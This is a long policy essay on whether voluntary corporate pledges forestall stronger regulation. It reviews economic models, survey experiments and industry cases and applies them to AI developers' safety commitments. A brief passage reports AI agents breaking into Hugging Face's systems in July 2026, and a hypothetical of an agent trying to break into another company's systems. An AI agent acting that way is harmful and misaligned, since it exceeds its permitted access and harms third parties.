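Restraint can make stronger rules less likely, but a company can also use it to get them. Lyon's example is DuPont, the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigeration that damage the ozone layer. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol, an international agreement, called for a 50% cut in CFC production by 1999. After new evidence of damage appeared in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop production by 1999. In 1990 governments amended the agreement to require a complete phase-out by 2000.

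DuPont had a lead in developing alternatives, so the tighter rule hurt its competitors more. Its promise also gave governments evidence that the change was affordable, and Lyon thinks such evidence can be more credible than lobbying. He expects this evidence to lead to better rules if officials weigh the interests of the environment, industry and consumers fairly. But officials who mainly want to protect a domestic company might use it to justify a rule that reduces competition and does little for the environment.

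A company that shows it can do more may then be required to do more. Puller (2006) calls this the "ratchet" effect and weighs it against the advantage of raising rivals' costs. A company that expects the ratchet effect to hurt it more than raising rivals' costs would help it has a reason to hold back improvements.

Lyon distinguishes industry-wide action, which is usually meant to avoid a rule, from a single company's attempt to gain an advantage through one. He treats government-run voluntary programmes separately. In the United States these tend to appear when regulation is unlikely, and they often come with subsidies or technical help. In 1993 the Clinton administration abandoned an energy tax after fierce opposition and offered voluntary climate programmes and subsidies instead. Lyon argues that if companies expect such a programme whenever a bill fails, they will spend more on defeating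 the bill. The prospect of a voluntary programme can therefore forestall a stronger rule.

Some voluntary schemes give companies a reason to support regulation. Lyon describes a plan under President George W. Bush to give companies credit for cutting greenhouse gases early. The credits would have value only if the government later made cuts mandatory, so companies that expected to earn them would benefit if it did.

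### Which assumptions fit AI pledges?

Of the assumptions in Maxwell and colleagues' model, binding restraint fits AI pledges worst. Developers can rewrite their own safety frameworks, and they have already withdrawn some pledges. The September accord is no more binding. A contract that let an outside body block a release would be closer to what the model assumes. Without such a contract, Glachant's model is a better guide, and the value of a pledge depends on whether the company expects Congress to act if it breaks the pledge.

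The effects of AI pledges are also harder for people to see than a fall in pollution. The law required chemical companies to report their toxic releases in pounds. AI developers have no comparable measure for the risk of a catastrophe, and the accord sets no common test, so a voter would find it hard to tell whether a company had done 3 units or 8.

Coordination fits better, since six large developers signed the same text. But some of them wanted a federal law in place of state laws, so they were not simply united against regulation. A pledge could therefore be part of an attempt to avoid one rule and obtain another, as with DuPont.

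If the companies were responding to the threat of regulation, the strength of their pledges should change with that threat. Senate talks had already stalled when they signed the accord, which might help explain why they promised so little. The Democrats' victory in November probably increased the threat, so Maxwell and colleagues' model predicts stronger pledges in 2027, unless companies decide that forestalling a strict law would cost too much. Stronger pledges could also have other causes, such as new evidence of danger.

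The saving in campaign costs is the least convincing reason to expect a public gain from AI pledges. If a stronger rule would noticeably reduce the chance of a catastrophe, campaigning for it costs very little compared with the benefit. In the model, companies would then have to offer nearly as much as the rule, or more, to keep people from campaigning. The accord offers far less than Warner's bill. People may have stayed out because they thought a campaign would fail or because each left it to someone else, in which case the accord did them little harm. But it may have harmed them a great deal if they stayed out because they believed it had dealt with the danger.

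## Do partial measures lower public demand for regulation?

Researchers have tested whether partial measures reduce public support for stronger rules, mostly with survey experiments on environmental policy. They tell some participants about a partial measure, tell others nothing or something unrelated, and compare how much each group supports the stronger rule. They assign participants to the groups at random, so a difference between the groups is good evidence that the measure caused it. The experiments are weaker evidence about politics, because supporting a rule in a survey takes no effort or sacrifice and legislators don't always follow public opinion.

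### Voluntary programmes across an industry

Malhotra and colleagues ran experiments on voters, government officials and activists to see how companies' voluntary programmes affected each group's demand for strict rules. They recruited the activists with help from Audubon, a bird conservation organisation. The experiments covered six environmental issues. For one issue, the government rule was a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink.

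Modest programmes lowered support for strict rules in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. A likely explanation is that when only some companies join, people can see that others are doing nothing, and a law is the usual way to deal with companies that won't act voluntarily. Once every company has joined, the remaining argument for a law is that the programme doesn't go far enough, and judging that takes some knowledge of the subject. The September accord is close to a modest, industry-wide programme, since its terms are thin and six large AI companies signed it.

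The experiments show that modest programmes can forestall stronger rules by reducing demand for them, but some of that reduction may be justified, so it doesn't prove that anyone was fooled. Suppose a strict rule would prevent 100 units of damage and cost 90. A well-informed person would support it. If a voluntary programme already prevents 20 of those units, the rule would prevent only 80 more, which is less than its cost, so the same person should now oppose it. Activists also have limited time and may sensibly move on to an industry that has done nothing.

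### When a company's example raises support

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found in two studies that announced changes in companies' practices could increase support for legislation, though the effect differed with people's political orientation. They had considered two competing predictions. News of the changes might lower support for a law, because the problem seems to be being dealt with, or raise it, because people start to see the practice as something that needs regulating.

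These findings may conflict with those of Malhotra and colleagues partly because the studies asked about different kinds of law. Dana and Nadler asked about laws mandating practices that companies had already adopted, such as sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs. If a large restaurant chain has given up eggs from caged hens, people learn that this is affordable, and a law would only require its competitors to do the same. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, the government rule went further than the voluntary programme. A company that switches to recycled plastic, for example, has not shown that it could manage without plastic packaging.

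The source of the message may matter too. One question in the American Bar Foundation's description of the project, *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, is whether an energy company's public recognition of climate change would make its customers and shareholders more willing to accept it as a fact. People who distrust campaigners may listen to a company, which would help explain why political orientation made a difference.

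If this explanation is right, a pledge by AI companies to hire outside auditors could raise support for mandatory audits while lowering support for a government board that sets its own standards. An experiment that measured only support for "AI regulation" would mix the two effects and might find no overall change.

Animal advocates have long had a version of this dispute. Some think cage-free pledges build momentum towards ending animal farming, and others think they make people comfortable with it. In *The Effects of Exposure to Information about Animal Welfare Reforms*, Harris, Ladak and Mathur (2022) gave each of 1,520 Americans an article about cage-free pledges, battery cages or traffic jams. They then measured opposition to animal farming on a seven-point scale, partly through questions about banning factory farms and slaughterhouses.

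People who read about the pledges scored 0.14 points higher than people who read about traffic jams (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.35), so the pledges may have had no effect, but a large drop in opposition is unlikely. Those who read about battery cages scored 0.23 points higher than the traffic group, a small but statistically significant difference. Harris and colleagues also found signs that reading about pledges made people more optimistic about further reform and more likely to think that other Americans cared about farmed animals. Both beliefs were associated with stronger opposition to animal farming. They found no evidence that reading about pledges affected opposition by changing beliefs about how well farms already treat animals, the change that critics of pledges fear.

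The stronger rule in this study was a ban on slaughterhouses, which few people expect the United States to adopt soon. A pledge could therefore hardly persuade them that a ban had become unnecessary. A pledge could do more to reduce support for a rule that is close to passing.

### Small steps and a carbon tax

Some experiments use a partial measure that people carry out themselves. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, a campaign in Japan encouraged households to save electricity. About four years later, Seth Werfel, a political scientist at Stanford, surveyed around 12,000 people there. He gave half of them a checklist to mark the energy-saving actions they had taken. According to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*, people who filled it in were about 13% less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions.

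Werfel's explanation in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017) is that household action makes people feel enough progress has been made. He later sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not seen it the first time. Kubota's *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (2017) reports that those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most. A checklist with only one very easy action had no clear effect. Both halves of the sample had lived through the same campaign, and Werfel varied whether they were reminded of their own efforts. His result is therefore about how people answer when they have those efforts in mind, and the effect may fade once they stop thinking about them.

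Other studies have had mixed results. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes an experiment with 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Those who read about the importance of individual action on climate change were less supportive of climate policy for agriculture. But *Moderating spillover* reports that reflecting on one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only when the policy's costs were framed as falling on individuals rather than industry. This is a reason to be cautious about applying Werfel's result to AI, where developers would bear most of the direct cost of a safety rule and few members of the public have done anything that could count as doing their part.

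A closer parallel comes from experiments in which the partial measure is itself a policy. Behavioural scientists asked people to imagine that they were policymakers deciding on a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some participants could only decide whether to adopt the tax. Others could also adopt a nudge, a policy that steers people without forbidding anything. This nudge would sign households up to a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. Participants offered the nudge could adopt both policies.

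| Experiment | Chose the tax when it was the only option | Chose the tax when the nudge was also available |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with more people | 72% | 63% |
| Same, with the tax's costs stressed | 46% | 38% |
| Costs stressed, nudge on renewable energy | 45% | 26% |
| Costs stressed, nudge on pensions | 44% | 44% |

The differences in the second and third rows are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the one in the fourth row is large. In the last row, a pension nudge did not change support for the carbon tax, which rules out the explanation that people just dislike adopting two policies at once.

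Policy expertise did little to prevent this effect. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, 76% supported the carbon tax when they considered it first, and 59% did when they considered the nudge first. Considering the tax first did not lower support for the nudge. Participants also tended to rate the nudge at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more.

In the last experiment, 70% of people supported the tax when they saw it first and 60% when they saw the nudge first. Support for the tax rose to 72% when the researchers added that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, and to 73% when they instead pointed out that the government could use the revenue to reduce other taxes. Neither message significantly reduced support for the nudge, so people who knew how little the nudge would do could still support both measures.

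This suggests that critics who call an AI pledge inadequate may undo some of its effect on public opinion without turning people against the pledge. But everyone in the experiment read the correction just before deciding, while a voter may see a headline about a pledge and never read the criticism. The researchers also had a good estimate of how little the nudge would achieve, and nobody has a comparable estimate for an AI pledge.

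Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal. Companies have some choice in whether to do this. One participant in the September accord called it a start, while a White House adviser said that companies were accepting responsibility for safety. If Raimi's advice for households also applies to companies, calling the accord a start should lower demand for a law less than saying that companies are accepting responsibility.

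### What is missing for AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI company's pledge lowers support for AI rules. The closest evidence is about what people want in general.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals that differed in whether they favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, but government control to control by firms by only about 3 points. Americans preferred government control, Brazilians leaned slightly towards the firms, and respondents overall had no clear preference between the two for AI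 in the workplace.

So the public would like a law, but many people don't strongly object to companies regulating themselves. On average, respondents rated even the less popular designs above the midpoint of the scale. A convincing pledge could therefore satisfy some of the demand for regulation. But the proposals presented self-regulation as an alternative to government control, and respondents weren't told that companies had already acted.

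Survey evidence suggests which beliefs a pledge would have to change to lower demand for regulation. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), people's views on whether existing EU rules were adequate were among the best predictors of their support for legal requirements. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) surveyed Americans and found that trust in AI may reduce support for government intervention, while trust in government went with more support for both soft and strong rules. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI. These results suggest that a pledge would lower demand mainly by convincing people that the technology is under control, and less by making them like the company. Because the findings are correlational, they cannot show that changing the belief would change the demand.

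*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) did vary safeguards. Members of the public and AI researchers imagined that they worked at a technology company and had come to believe its largest model had subjective experience. Some were told that safeguards were in place and others that there were none. But the study measured support for the company's project rather than support for regulation, and someone can approve of a project with safeguards while still wanting the law to require them.

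A direct test would copy the design of Malhotra and colleagues. Some participants would read about a pledge and others about an unrelated subject, with a third group reading about AI risk and no pledge. Without that third group, an article about a pledge could raise support for regulation just by reminding people that AI is dangerous, and this would hide any reassurance. The researchers would then vary:

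- how many developers signed
- whether the pledge covers internal controls only or lets an outsider block a release
- whether companies had broken earlier promises
- whether the announcement presents the pledge as a first step or as a solution

Experiments on whether a voluntary safety pledge lowers public demand for regulation would need to include questions about specific rules, with at least one that makes the pledge compulsory and one that goes well beyond it. They should also repeat the questions a few weeks later and give participants a chance to write to a legislator, since a rule's chances of passing depend on people who will make some effort to support it.

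The study would have to be large. Harris and colleagues calculated that they needed about 1,500 people, split into three groups, to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting half that difference would take four times as many people, or about 2,000 per group, and adding any of the variations above would take more.

The effect on a rule's chances would also depend on its initial level of support. If a pledge lowered support from 70% to 55%, the rule would still have a majority, and its chance of passing might barely change. The same drop from 55% to 40% would remove that majority and could stop the rule from passing. In December 2025, Americans were among the strongest supporters of AI regulation in the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied, yet Congress had passed no general law on AI safety. Public opinion may not have been the obstacle, in which case a pledge that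 slightly lowered support would have done very little to forestall a law.

### Accidents as a source of demand

People also demand rules when something goes wrong, so a safeguard that works can forestall rules by preventing the failures that would have warned the public. Companies can most easily prevent frequent failures, which tend to be small, while rare, large failures may remain as likely as before.

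Suppose that, without safeguards, five small accidents would occur over the next few years. Each would do 2 units of damage and have a 10% chance of prompting a strong rule. The rule would come too late for the small accidents but would prevent 100 units of damage from a large one. The chance that at least one of the five prompts the rule is about 41%. Safeguards that stop four of them prevent 8 units of damage but lower that chance to 10%, which raises the expected damage from the large accident by about 31 units.

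The result depends heavily on how likely each accident is to prompt the rule. If that chance were only 1%, the same safeguards would still save 8 units and would lose about 4 by making the rule less likely. The gain and loss are equal at a chance of about 2%. If only the first accident gets any attention, because people then become used to accidents, there is no such loss, since one accident still happens and the other four would have changed no votes.

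The argument is open to doubt for other reasons too. A safeguard that stops small failures may also reduce the chance of a large one, especially if both have the same cause. Small accidents may lead to rules designed for small accidents, which would not address the main danger. Small accidents also harm people now. In the example, each does only 2 units of harm, but if each did 10, stopping four would prevent 40 units, more than the expected harm from making the rule less likely.

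It may also be possible to warn legislators of a danger without an accident. If a safeguard stops an AI agent from breaking into another company's systems, the developer still knows that the agent tried. A duty to report such attempts would give legislators some of the information an accident would have. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reporting, as Lau and colleagues note. Congress would probably respond less to a report of a near miss than to an accident, since most near misses have no victims to testify and are less newsworthy.

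### After the summer of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is the best recent test of whether AI accidents create demand for rules. Bills followed, and some later activity in Washington dealt specifically with incidents. According to Lau and colleagues, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, partly to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. Democrats and outside groups signalled that their oversight plans would include how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

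This fits the claim that visible failures put a subject on the agenda. It is weaker evidence that they produce a rule quickly, since Congress still had no agreed bill in December. The incident may also have helped bring about the accord, which companies signed about ten weeks later. An accident can create pressure for a strong rule and then lead to a partial measure that relieves that pressure, so counting accidents without checking how companies responded would give a poor estimate of their effect.

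Company positions are hard to interpret for a similar reason. AP reported in 2026 that technology chief executives were calling for regulation. They may have called for it because they feared another incident, but the companies also wanted one federal law to replace many state laws, and would have wanted that even if their agents had never attacked anyone.

More than half of voters in the November midterm elections said in NBC's exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll does not show that the summer's events had turned AI safety into a voting issue or that the accord had failed to calm anyone.

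The question combines AI with data centres, so a voter who objected to a data centre near home could give the same answer as one who feared a catastrophe. It also measures how much the issue matters to voters, not whether they want more or less regulation, so the figure includes people who think regulation would hand the lead to China. The figure dates from after the incident, and there is no comparable figure from before July.

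Five days before the election, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had identified a former executive with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as a Chinese intelligence asset. The story drew attention to AI chips and China, and had nothing to do with rogue agents. Democrats also won large majorities, 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Voters had many reasons to turn against the president's party, and the new majority would probably have investigated AI companies more aggressively regardless of what happened in July.

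Lundgren and Tallberg's survey found that Americans already supported regulating AI in December 2025, before the incident. The incident therefore can't have created that support, though it may have made people care more about regulation. The survey also found that people who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of regulation, which makes some effect from the incident plausible.

Any poll that was under way when news of the break-in became public could provide better evidence. People who answered just before the news and just after it should be alike in most respects, so a jump in demand for regulation between the two groups would be hard to attribute to the election or Nvidia. A poll that spanned 29 September would allow the same comparison for the accord, but the White House event and the argument over Warner's bill happened on the same day, and voters who heard about one may well have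 heard about the other.

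## What happened when other industries and movements accepted partial measures?

Experiments can show that a partial measure lowers support for a stronger rule, but not what then happens to the rule. Several industries adopted partial measures decades ago while governments were considering stronger rules, so enough time has passed to see whether governments adopted them. It is harder to tell what would have happened without the partial measures.

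### German industry and the energy tax

In December 1994, Germany needed something to announce at a climate conference in Berlin the following spring. According to the European Environment Agency's case study *Germany*, the government threatened industry with a carbon and energy tax and an ordinance on waste heat. Industry associations had discussed a voluntary agreement since 1990 without concluding one. In March 1995, fifteen of them declared that they would cut carbon dioxide emissions per unit of output by "up to 20%" between 1987 and 2005.

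The associations almost certainly wanted to forestall the tax and the ordinance. The agency lists avoiding each as a main reason for joining, and most associations made their targets conditional on the government introducing neither. Some hesitated because they feared ending up with both the agreement and the tax.

The targets required very little. The associations set them without real negotiation, and people involved told the agency that they had often chosen easy ones. *German Industry's Declaration on Climate Protection* (Kübler, 1998) found that industry had met most of its 2005 commitments by 1995.

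Cement makers, for example, promised to cut their fuel use per kilogram of cement by 20%, from 3,510 kilojoules in 1987 to 2,800 in 2005. By 1995 they had already reached 3,000. Much of that fall came from eastern Germany, where fuel use per kilogram dropped by a quarter between 1987 and 1995, compared with about 6% in the west. The agency attributes such gains in the east to reunification rather than to efforts to cut CO2. Böhringer and Frondel, in *Assessing Voluntary Commitments*, extended the industry's fuel-use trend from 1974 to 1995 out to 2005, and the result almost exactly matched the target. The trend is a rough guide to what would have happened without the promise, since the easiest savings may run out, but cement was the only industry with enough earlier data for them to make even this estimate.

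If the declaration achieved almost nothing, even a slight fall in the tax's chance of passing would have left people worse off. It is less clear whether the declaration did lower that chance. Böhringer and Rutherford write that voluntary agreements led several OECD countries to suspend CO2 tax plans. But the European Environment Agency says the German tax stalled because people already paid a special tax for reunification and were hostile to new ones. Industry would also have fought the tax with or without an agreement. In a 1995 joint statement with Keidanren, its Japanese counterpart, the German industry federation said that the cost of an energy tax would be far out of proportion to its ecological benefits.

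The tax did come in 1999, when a new government of Social Democrats and Greens introduced an ecological tax reform with reduced rates for manufacturers. Industry and government signed a version of the agreement in November 2000 in which the government agreed to postpone regulation and to take industry's contribution into account in the tax, according to the International Energy Agency's *Agreement with Industry on CO2 Emissions Cuts*. European Sources Online describes that agreement as the core tool for German industry, alongside the tax reform and several energy laws. So the declaration may have delayed and weakened the tax, but it didn't prevent it. The change of government probably did more to bring the tax about than any disappointment with the declaration.

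Public criticism also improved the declaration. In 1996 the associations dropped the words "up to", moved the base year to 1990 and agreed to have an independent institute verify their reports. Twelve of them added targets for total emissions.

### European cars

In the mid-1990s the European Union wanted new cars to emit an average of 120 grams of CO2 per kilometre, and could have passed a law requiring it. In 1998 the European car makers' association instead promised an average of 140 grams by 2008, down from about 186 in 1995. The European Commission accepted the offer and said it would consider a law if the companies fell short.

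New cars in the EU averaged about 154 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2008, so carmakers had delivered roughly 70% of the cut they promised. The European Commission had already concluded in 2007 that the voluntary approach would not be enough, and in 2009 the EU adopted a binding limit of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, with fines for each gram above it. The average on the official test fell below 130 grams in 2013, though emissions on the road fell much less than the test results suggested.

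There is a strong case that the promise delayed legislation, because the Commission had explicitly made legislation conditional on the promise failing. That put off the decision for about nine years. Even without the promise, a law might not have passed in 1998, since countries with large car industries, above all Germany, resisted strict limits even in 2009. The promise also achieved more than the German declaration had. Average emissions fell by 32 grams, although some of this would have happened anyway as buyers switched to diesel.

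The agreement also made the law easier to write. To check whether the companies were keeping their promise, the EU set up a system for recording the emissions of new cars in every member state. By the time it legislated, it had years of data, and the industry had missed its own target.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a set of codes with more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt.

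*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) notes that the codes specified what firms should do but not how much pollution they should cut. Firms assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for failing to comply. A member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox compared members with other American chemical firms, weighting each firm's emissions by toxicity and adjusting for the size and type of its plants. Members were dirtier than other firms to begin with, and between 1990 and 1996 they improved more slowly. The second result is less secure because it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a test that relies on the few firms that joined or left in those years.

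The comparison could also mislead if firms joined because they found pollution unusually hard to cut. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove this bias in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*. A company might join Responsible Care because of pressure over its plant in New Jersey, and its plant in Louisiana would be enrolled too, for reasons unrelated to that plant. They used such differences between a company's plants to predict membership across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants did not cut pollution per employee more than similar plants owned by non-members, and in some versions of the analysis their toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7–9% higher. The average plant was improving by 6% a year, so that difference would cancel about a year of progress.

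So Responsible Care probably did little to reduce pollution, at least before the association introduced outside certification in 2002. The dispute is over whether it also held back regulation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study by Michael Givel, who used confidential industry documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort to prevent regulation. Nick Basta reports a similar view in the trade press, that the industry acted quickly after Bhopal to head off "an avalanche of regulation".

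If that was the aim, the programme failed in at least one important respect. Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1990, a year after the programme began, requiring the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set binding technology standards for 188 hazardous air pollutants, many of which came from the same chemical plants. In Britain, where the industry had also adopted Responsible Care, critics used the tenth anniversary to call for stronger regulation, according to Process Engineering's *Responsible Care racks up ten years of action* (2000). The law might have gone further without the programme, but neither study of pollution tests that. Givel's documents are better evidence of the industry's aims than of its results.

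### Fewer inspections

A partial measure can also weaken the enforcement of existing rules. In 1991 the EPA invited companies to join its 33/50 programme and cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett studied the same 17 chemicals. The EPA could not enforce the targets. It invited 10,167 firms over the programme's life, and 1,294 joined.

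The EPA said that participants in its voluntary 33/50 program would not get relaxed oversight or enforcement in return, according to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*. But in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, Innes and Sam (2008) studied 319 manufacturers and estimated that, by 1995, participation had reduced Clean Air Act inspections of a firm's plants by 37% and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44%, beyond any reduction that inspectors might have made because the plants had become cleaner. Firms seem to have expected less scrutiny, since those that had recently faced inspections or enforcement were more likely to join.

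Whether the public lost by this depends on how much pollution the programme prevented. Innes and Sam estimate that participation cut releases by more than 45% of participants' 1990 level, a reduction that may have justified fewer inspections. An earlier study by Khanna and Damon put the effect below 19%. Vidovic and Khanna later argued that the effect disappears once the analysis accounts for changes over time that affected all firms. If they are right, companies got lighter enforcement in exchange for cuts they would have made anyway. Fewer inspections may also mean missed violations involving other pollutants, which the 33/50 figures would not show.

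None of this involved a proposed law. The text of the existing law stayed the same, but the law became less demanding in practice for participating firms.

### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known example of a partial measure that led to a stronger rule. In 1987, governments agreed to halve production of ozone-damaging CFCs. In 1990, they replaced the cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

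The 1987 agreement helped by requiring governments to review the limits regularly against new science, starting in 1990, and by letting them tighten limits on chemicals already covered without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty. It also gave manufacturers a reason to develop substitutes, and DuPont promised to stop making CFCs only months after governments signed the agreement.

But new evidence of damage was arriving at the same time. Scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and by 1988 they had linked it to CFCs. Governments might have agreed to a complete phase-out by about 1990 even if they had failed to agree on anything in 1987. It would probably have taken them longer, because they would have had neither a treaty to build on nor an industry preparing to comply, but this can't be tested.

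An earlier partial measure on the same chemicals turned out less well. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays, their best-known use. The EPA proposed limits on other uses in 1980 but never completed them, and CFC use in refrigeration, foams and solvents kept growing. One possible explanation is that the ban persuaded people that the government had solved the problem. There are other good explanations, though. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, disliked new environmental rules, and in the early 1980s scientists lowered their estimates of how much ozone would be lost.

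In 1984, a researcher could have cited the ban on CFC aerosols as a partial measure that forestalled stronger regulation, but by 1990 it looked like the first of several steps.

### Animal welfare and abolition

Animal advocates have argued about partial measures for decades. Gary Francione, an American legal scholar, thinks welfare reforms entrench the use of animals because larger cages or gentler slaughter make people more comfortable eating animal products. He also thinks producers accept such reforms mainly when they cost little or improve efficiency. He wants advocates to promote veganism and the abolition of animal use instead. His opponents reply that each reform gets people used to the idea that animals' interests count, raises the cost of animal farming and leaves campaigners better organised for the next demand.

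California's laws on hens fit the second view. In 2008 voters approved a measure requiring that hens have room to turn around and spread their wings. Ten years later they approved a stricter one, which required cage-free housing and banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, including eggs from other states.

The European Union's record is more mixed. In 1999 it passed a ban on the barest cages that took effect in 2012, but it still allowed larger "enriched" cages, and many farmers bought them. In 2021 the Commission promised that by 2023 it would propose an end to cages, but it missed that deadline. Farmers who recently paid for enriched cages have a reason to oppose a further ban, so the first reform may have made a second one harder to pass, even as it increased public interest in one.

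Neither example tests Francione's main claim. The stronger rule he wants is an end to animal farming, and a state can go from cages to cage-free barns without getting any closer to that. Evidence about shoppers has the same limitation. The economist Jayson Lusk found that Californians bought more cage-free and organic eggs, and fewer of other kinds, as press coverage of the 2008 measure increased. Supporters of reform can cite this as momentum, but Francione could say that people who might have given up eggs had found a kind they felt comfortable buying. Harris and colleagues' experiment on cage-free pledges comes closer to testing his claim because it measured opposition to animal farming itself, and its results make a large complacency effect unlikely.

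The Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies social movements, has examined whether animal welfare reforms build momentum for further change or lead to complacency. *Momentum vs. complacency from welfare reforms* (Anthis, 2017) sets out the arguments on both sides, and the institute planned to update it. The institute's leaders favoured welfare reforms, and most of the animal advocacy researchers it surveyed expected momentum. The survey is a useful summary of informed opinion, but most of these researchers want to help animals and many work with groups that campaign for reforms. *Key Lessons From Social Movement History*, a review of case studies from other movements, is more cautious. It recommends that advocates reduce the risk of unintended harm from incremental tactics, and acknowledges that some of its recommendations rest on weak evidence.

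Better evidence would not settle all of the disagreement. Someone who thinks that animals have a right not to be used may refuse to campaign for larger cages even if larger cages would bring abolition closer.

### Why these cases can't give a base rate

The roughly even split among these cases doesn't show how often partial measures forestall stronger rules, because people remember the cases in which something notable happened afterwards. Böhringer and Frondel cite an OECD count of more than 350 voluntary environmental schemes in its member countries, and most of them never come up in this debate. Suppose that 20 of those schemes delayed a stronger rule, 10 hastened one and 320 made no difference. A writer could easily find two good examples of each effect, even though the true rate of forestalling in this example is about 6%.

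Some of the most successful forestalling may also leave no public record. The German government threatened a tax openly, so there is a record of what industry hoped to avoid. If a voluntary scheme had persuaded officials never to propose a tax, historians would have no abandoned bill to study. Stronger rules that are adopted are much easier to find, so a count based on public records would probably overstate how often partial measures lead to stronger rules.

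The result also depends on when someone judges the measure. In 2005 the car makers' promise seemed to have succeeded in avoiding a law, but four years later there was one. It matters just as much which stronger rule the measure is compared with. California's first hen measure was a step forward if the goal was cage-free housing, but perhaps a failure if the goal was abolition.

A better study would choose rules that legislatures were seriously considering, before anyone knew the outcomes. It would then follow, for perhaps twenty years, both the industries that offered a voluntary measure and those that refused. The OECD's list contains only schemes that companies and governments adopted, so it can't show how often the stronger rule would have passed without them.

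## Have AI companies' voluntary commitments delayed binding rules?

AI companies have been making voluntary safety commitments to governments since July 2023. Their record is shorter than those of the chemical and car industries, and at the end of 2026 the United States still had no general law on AI safety. But reporters and researchers have followed these commitments closely, so for each one we can ask which binding rule governments were considering and what became of it.

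### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have people attack their models before release to find dangerous flaws, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to guard unreleased model weights against theft, and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do.

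The companies also wrote that they intended to keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. In October 2023, three months after the commitments were announced, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and the results of their safety tests. This made part of what the companies had promised mandatory. The commitments may not have sped up the order, because the White House had said in July that it was already drafting one, but there is no sign that they delayed it.

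President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* points out that nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments. The stopgap therefore outlasted the binding rule that had partly replaced it. An executive order is easy to undo, but a statute would probably have survived the change of president, so the more important question is whether the commitments made Congress less likely to pass one.

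The Biden administration followed the 2023 order by asking Congress to legislate on AI. A bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer held forums on the subject for most of a year. In May 2024 the group published a roadmap that recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and gave some support to testing and transparency requirements. Thirteen organisations argued in a "shadow report" that the roadmap did too little to regulate the industry. AP found that little came of the roadmap.

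In 2023, a law firm suggested that the commitments might reduce the urgency in Congress. This sequence fits that prediction, but it is also what one would expect from Congress without the commitments. AP notes that Congress has long been reluctant to regulate technology companies, and that a bipartisan bill on children's online safety has repeatedly stalled. That bill was unrelated to the AI commitments, which suggests that Congress did not need a White House pledge as a reason not to act, though the comparison is rough because social media companies have also made voluntary changes.

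### Did the companies keep their promises?

Wang, Huang and two colleagues checked how far the 16 companies had kept the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and gave a point for each indicator where they found enough evidence that the company had done what it promised.

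| | Score |
|---|---|
| Average, all 16 companies | 53% |
| Highest (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Lowest (Apple) | 13% |
| Average on protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on protecting model weights. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, had the six highest overall scores, each at least 60%. Companies that signed earlier also tended to do better. Apple signed only about five months before the cut-off.

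A low score does not prove that a company broke its word. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and a company might have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some commitments were also a poor fit for some signers, since a company that mostly doesn't develop models has few weights to protect. The fairest reading of the 17% is that outsiders had almost no way to tell whether most of these companies were protecting their models.

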